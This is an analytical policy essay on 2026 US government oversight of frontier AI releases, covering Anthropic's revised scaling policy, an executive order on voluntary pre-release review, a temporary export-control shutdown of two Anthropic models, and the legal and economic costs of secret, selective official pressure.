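Anthropic rewrote one of the industry's strongest promises in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' capabilities. The new version drops the commitment to pause unilaterally and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised instead to report regularly on its models' risks and to publish a list of safety goals. It also said it might still delay development in some circumstances, including when it was ahead of its competitors.

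Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors continued. In the invented race above, a developer that stays careful while its rival rushes gets 30 instead of 35, and the rival rushes either way. If Anthropic paused and less careful developers overtook it, the world might well be no safer.

The counter-argument is that the promise mattered only in that situation, because a company doesn't need a policy to make it pause when pausing has no downside. No pause under the old policy ever became public, so Anthropic dropped the commitment before anyone could see whether it would hold. Outsiders can't rely much on a policy that the company can change whenever it makes competing harder, however sincere the people who wrote it.

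Companies do sometimes keep promises that are hard to keep. In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threats. But a government would be unwise to plan on that kind of conviction.

### The June order and the export controls

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he had withdrawn an earlier draft. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. It told officials to design a voluntary review, which would work like this:

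1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to attack computer networks.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
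4. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as coming before public release. It also notes that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that follows the process could therefore, in principle, keep a model from the public indefinitely.

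The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS the order was "a step in the right direction" but worried that it described the models it covered too vaguely.

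Ten days later the government forced two models off the market. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 after weeks of testing with the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release. They were apparently alarmed by Amazon's report of a jailbreak that could give anyone access to the model's hacking abilities.

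In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that later sued for records, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

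Export controls normally keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. According to Just Security, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so with chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority "plausible" but the facts unclear. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered citizens of every foreign country. Anthropic might also have qualified for an exception for widely distributed software, according to the same essay.

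Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that, in the demonstration the company saw, the jailbreak exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak was reason enough for a recall. The Next Web (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

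Commerce first let trusted partners, whom it did not name, use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

By then OpenAI had changed its own plans. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as writing, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July, and it took place the next day.

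This is the clearest known case of a leading American developer holding back a finished model because officials asked it to. Before 12 June, Anthropic had refused a request to pause, and OpenAI agreed to a similar request two weeks after the export controls. The controls gave every developer a reason to raise its estimate of *p* in the compliance condition. But two companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the administration, might have agreed anyway. CAISI played little part in either decision.

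### The framework nobody may read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time, at the end of July, and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with some smaller firms. The White House said it would not publish the text. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

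People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of those details. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which of its employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

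Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Later that month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Semafor. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the main documents.

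The Office of the National Cyber Director refused in a letter of 30 October, withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are emails and a letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before release. The government pointed to only one record for the framework's legal authority, a 24 May draft of the executive order. By early November, no court seemed to have ruled on whether the government could withhold the records.

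The index may reveal more than the government intended. If officials spent the summer approving customer lists, they were doing more than examining models for flaws. The emails also began the day before OpenAI's limited launch, more than a month before the framework was finished.

### Licensing, emergency or unfinished law

Critics at both liberal and right-leaning think tanks describe the result as effectively a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides which models developers may release, when, and to whom, and that the export controls are an implicit threat behind every later request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company has to do to get approval.

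The evidence for this view is good but incomplete. OpenAI waited for permission, and officials cleared its partners one list at a time. But a real licensing system applies to everyone, and this arrangement exempts open models and perhaps many less advanced closed ones. Nobody outside the process knows whether any company has declined to take part since August, or what happened to it if it did.

The administration's defenders see the June action as a response to an emergency. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (repeated in Transformer). A government that believes a product could help criminals break into hospitals and banks cannot reasonably wait for Congress to act. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that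 another administration might have done the same.

If the danger was as great as officials feared, losing two models for 18 days did little harm by comparison. It is hard to judge whether the danger was that great, because the government has published no evidence and the most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had strong reasons to play it down. An emergency also doesn't explain the emails that continued into September. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) makes a more modest criticism, that the government had no proportionate remedy. It could tolerate the jailbreak or shut the model down for everyone, but it had no established way to order a repair by a deadline.

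A third group likes the structure of the June order and wants Congress to make it compulsory. Three days after the order, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it had created the "scaffolding" of a workable system. She thinks the most useful part is a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A law needs such a test, and Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI provided a weaker basis for one.

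The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists gaps in a voluntary system. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. A law could require developers to take part, but it could not guarantee enough skilled testers to make good use of the 30 days. The NSA's test also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mainly good at designing pathogens could pass.

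Some developers support compulsion too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Anthropic repeated after the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI has also said it wants mandatory evaluations. Large developers can afford such rules more easily than their smaller competitors can, which is a reason to view their support with some suspicion.

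Of the three views, the case for a law looks strongest because it doesn't depend on whether officials were right about Fable 5. If they were, they should have had a better tool than a rule about foreign military intelligence, and if they were wrong, Anthropic should have been able to appeal before its customers lost access. The Center for American Progress suggests giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

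### Legal limits on official pressure

Officials may legally ask a company for many things and warn it that they are considering a rule. Wu (2011) defended this practice in *Agency Threats*. He argued that when an industry is changing fast, an agency that writes a formal rule too early may fix the wrong answer in law for years. A warning is quicker and easier to revise as the agency learns more. His description of a fast-changing industry seems to fit AI in 2026. But Wu was defending threats as a way to manage a period of uncertainty, with formal rules or enforcement to follow once the agency understood the problem better.

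The usual objection to such threats is that they avoid the safeguards on formal power. To make a rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, answer comments and defend the result in court. It can threaten a chief executive by telephone without doing any of this, and the company may be too afraid of the agency to complain.

The US Supreme Court set a constitutional limit on official threats in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in May 2024. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not threaten a third party to punish or suppress views they dislike. They may still criticise those views and try to persuade.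 Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by considering factors such as the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, and whether the message mentions consequences for refusing.

*Vullo* gives AI developers limited protection because it concerns pressure to suppress speech, while a request to delay a model because it can break into computers is about security. The case would matter much more if officials made approval of a model conditional on changes to its political answers, or punished a developer for its opinions. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon found retaliation of that kind, but in a different dispute.

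A company or customer also faces practical obstacles in court. The export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to rely on narrower grounds, such as the Constitution. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said the government had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. A business that can't get an AI model early would have the same difficulty, unless the developer announces the government's request as openly as OpenAI did. A challenger who wins may still get no remedy. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

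### What secret and selective threats cost

A threat changes a company's behavior only if the company thinks cooperating will make it safer. Suppose a developer has a model worth 100 to it, and sees a 10% chance of losing the model if it ignores officials and an 8% chance if it does everything they ask. Cooperating saves it an expected 2. If the government published its criteria, and meeting them cut the risk to 1%, cooperating would save it an expected 9, although the threat would be no harsher. Anthropic's experience points towards the first case. Its model had gone through government testing before launch, and CEPA, a think tank, objects that the government disabled it anyway within 24 hours of a complaint from another company.

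A developer that can't tell which abilities will alarm officials may also become too cautious and hold back useful features, including ones that help hospitals find flaws in their own networks. Neither the company nor the public would learn whether the caution was necessary.

Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most. But the June order provides for classifying only the benchmarking process, not how a company applies, how officials choose trusted partners or how a developer can dispute a decision. Those rules would be of little use to an attacker. The government may have a better reason to withhold the partners' names, which it says come from developers' confidential customer lists.

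Secrecy also prevents the kind of checking that exposed Responsible Care. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to publish their emissions, and Wang and colleagues could score the White House commitments because the companies had made them in public. Nobody can do the same for a framework whose terms, members and results are all hidden, though it might be working very well.

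Secrecy hurts smaller companies more than large ones. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules and most of their competitors have not. Fortune (2026) found that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. A start-up can't design a model to meet a threshold it has never seen, and an investor can't tell whether the start-up will be allowed to sell what it builds.

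The government's choice of target can do as much damage as its secrecy. When Commerce acted against Anthropic, the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the action was a safety measure or a punishment. That doubt matters even if officials acted in good faith, because a developer that believes the government goes after its enemies will put its effort into staying on good terms with the White House and may find lobbyists more useful than safety tests.
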